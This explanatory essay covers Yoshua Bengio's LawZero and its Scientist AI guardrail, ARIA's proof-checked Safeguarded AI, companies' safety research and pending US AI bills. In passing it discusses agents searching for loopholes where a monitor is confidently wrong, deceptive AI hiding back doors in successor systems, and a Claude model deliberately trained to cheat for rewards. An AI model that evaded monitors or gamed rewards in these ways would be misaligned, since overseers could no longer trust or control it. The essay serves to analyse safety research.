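LawZero began with US$30 million, and a Gates Foundation grant later took its funding past US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026, LawZero announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). It will also open a Berlin office and set up dedicated computing in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Patriquin (2026)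 reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and hoped to have 100 within a year.

The commitment is worth a little over US$200 million. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 alone, roughly 25 times as much. LawZero can probably afford both demonstrations, but Bengio expects training a full-scale model from scratch to cost billions. In an open letter in October, Bengio (2026) wrote that LawZero had a plan to secure "billions more".

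### Bengio's case for adoption

Bengio mainly argues that companies could keep most of what they already use. Scientist AI would use the same kinds of neural network, the same raw data and the same basic training technique, so it would benefit from improvements others make to these. Only the training objective and how the data is presented would change. The guardrail would require even less change, since a company could add it to the monitors it already runs.

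An add-on could be useful even if it were worse than those monitors. Suppose a company's own monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and LawZero's misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 3%. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, noted that Anthropic had used its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. Two copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses that a guardrail built on different principles might not have.

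Wiblin also raised the worry that a system that only predicts will learn less than one that acts and sees what happens. Bengio replied that Scientist AI could learn from records of what other agents did and what followed, and that a good predictor can work out which experiments would be most informative. He also expects it to reason better than current models, because it would have to build arguments from statements with consistent probabilities. These replies are plausible but untested, and many of the most useful records would probably come from agents trained in the way he wants to replace.

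The guardrail's size is a harder problem. Bengio said that a guardrail needs less computing than the agent it watches because it specialises in harm. But he also criticised companies' small monitors because a smarter agent could find their loopholes. He answers that Scientist AI would recognise when it was unsure and refuse. That helps only if it is unsure when it would otherwise be wrong, and an agent looking for loopholes would search for cases where it is confident and wrong. A guardrail as large as the agent would avoid some of this but would roughly double the cost of computing.

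No frontier developer appears to have announced that it is testing Scientist AI. Companies may still lack interest because their attention is limited, but unpublished mathematics no longer explains it, since LawZero released the safety case in July. Starting with an add-on that companies can try quickly is a reasonable response to their limited attention. Wiblin suggested that a company that was falling behind might also have more reason to bet on a different method, and Bengio found this plausible. Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development, has mentioned the Canadian AI company Cohere as a possible partner.

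Bengio's October letter may make it harder to get LawZero's guardrail adopted. In it, he urged people who put safety first to leave frontier developers. Those who leave could help LawZero, but they are also the people most likely to push for its guardrail inside a company. WhatsApp, for example, adopted Signal's protocol with the help of a founder and engineers who wanted it.

### Safeguarded AI

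The British research agency ARIA began a more mathematical project, Safeguarded AI, in 2024, with a budget of £59 million. Bengio joined as scientific director that August. David Dalrymple, who led the programme, proposed a design with three parts: a mathematical model of whatever the AI is to control, a precise rule for what counts as safe, and software that checks a proof that the AI's plan obeys the rule. The software rejects any plan without a valid proof, so nobody has to trust the AI.

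Take a reservoir whose level must never exceed 100 units. In the mathematical model, rain adds at most 3 units an hour. If $h_t$ is the level now, $i_t$ the rain and $r_t$ the water released over the next hour, then

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + i_t - r_t.$$

An AI proposes always releasing at least $h_t - 97$ units from a reservoir whose current level is $h_t$. If at most 3 units flow in, the next level is at most $h_t + 3 - (h_t - 97) = 100$, so the plan is safe however the AI came up with it. But if a storm adds 5 units, the reservoir can overflow even though the proof is correct.

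ARIA planned to demonstrate the approach in practical settings such as electricity grids, where better control could save money and prevent failures. It also planned to give one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning. In late 2025 it dropped that grant and put more effort into the mathematical tools, because general models from frontier developers were already improving quickly at writing programs and proofs. An outsider with £18 million had little reason to compete with those developers in this area. The change also made the design more practical in one way, because anyone could use a commercial model to write the proofs and a small, trusted program to check them.

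Defining "safe" remains difficult even with better models. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that designs of the same general kind as Safeguarded AI need a formula that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, which he thinks is essentially impossible to write when people and society are involved. Scientist AI would instead use a description in ordinary language and become less certain when that description is ambiguous. His objection is convincing for a chatbot but not for a reservoir or a power grid, where engineers already write down exact limits. Safeguarded AI may therefore produce something useful without giving frontier developers a reason to change their main products.

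### How much companies do themselves

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published little research on safer designs between January 2022 and July 2024, which left more for outsiders to do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 papers on safe AI development that the three companies published in that period. Two (3%) were about safety by design, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful, and 19 were about understanding what happens inside a model.

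Companies may keep useful research secret, so Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of work would affect a company's reputation, its regulatory compliance and the usefulness of its products. They concluded that companies' incentives to pursue three areas would probably not grow much: safety by design, the safety of interacting AI systems, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them.

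Their expectation about model organisms already looks too pessimistic, since in 2026 Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude to cheat for rewards. They had also found no company papers on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, yet by 2026 developers were using models to monitor other models. Companies' research priorities can change within two years.

The evidence on safety by design is mixed. In 2025, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind helped create CaMeL, whose guarantee comes from the system's structure. But none of the 16 people who wrote LawZero's safety paper lists a frontier developer as an employer, and neither Scientist AI nor Safeguarded AI has an announced adopter among these companies. These examples are not a new count, but they fit the 2024 finding fairly well.

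### Customers other than frontier developers

If frontier developers aren't interested, outsiders could look for adopters among the companies that use AI. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an August 2026 essay by a security specialist at a software company, argues that every organisation using AI needs its own safety staff. The essay is about where those staff should work, but much of its reasoning also applies to safer designs. Some failures occur only after a model is connected to real data and given permission to act. Other industries also place duties on the users of dangerous products. For example, US regulators have expected banks since 2011 to test the quantitative models they use, including those they buy.

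A bank could put LawZero's guardrail between an AI agent and the bank's payment system without the model developer's permission. It might have good commercial reasons to, since some large insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI. A few years of use in banks and hospitals would also produce better evidence than a laboratory demonstration and could earn LawZero money.

But a bank that adds a guardrail can't retrain the underlying model or see what happens inside the company that made it. Bengio is especially worried that developers will use deceptive AI systems to design their successors, and that those systems could hide back doors in the code. The bank's guardrail would do nothing about that. Selling to users may be the best way to get the design used, but it would probably reduce everyday harms much more than the risk that led him to found LawZero.

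### Bills before the US Congress

Legislation could give frontier developers a stronger reason to consider safer designs. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive provision | Possible effect on demand for safer designs |
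|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Small, unless the regulator starts blocking models |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Companies might need stronger evidence of safety |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Preventing an incident would save the developer money |

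The SAFE AI Act comes closest to forcing adoption of a product like LawZero's guardrail, because it would make companies liable for harmful actions whatever method they used to prevent them. However, it has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act's effect would depend on what the regulator accepted as evidence. If a company could get approval with the tests it already runs, it would have little reason to adopt a new design. Bengio wrote in October that he didn't expect sufficient regulation in time.

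Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Depending on how regulators applied it, the law could stop LawZero or anyone else from building a full-scale Scientist AI agent, but it would probably still allow a small guardrail.
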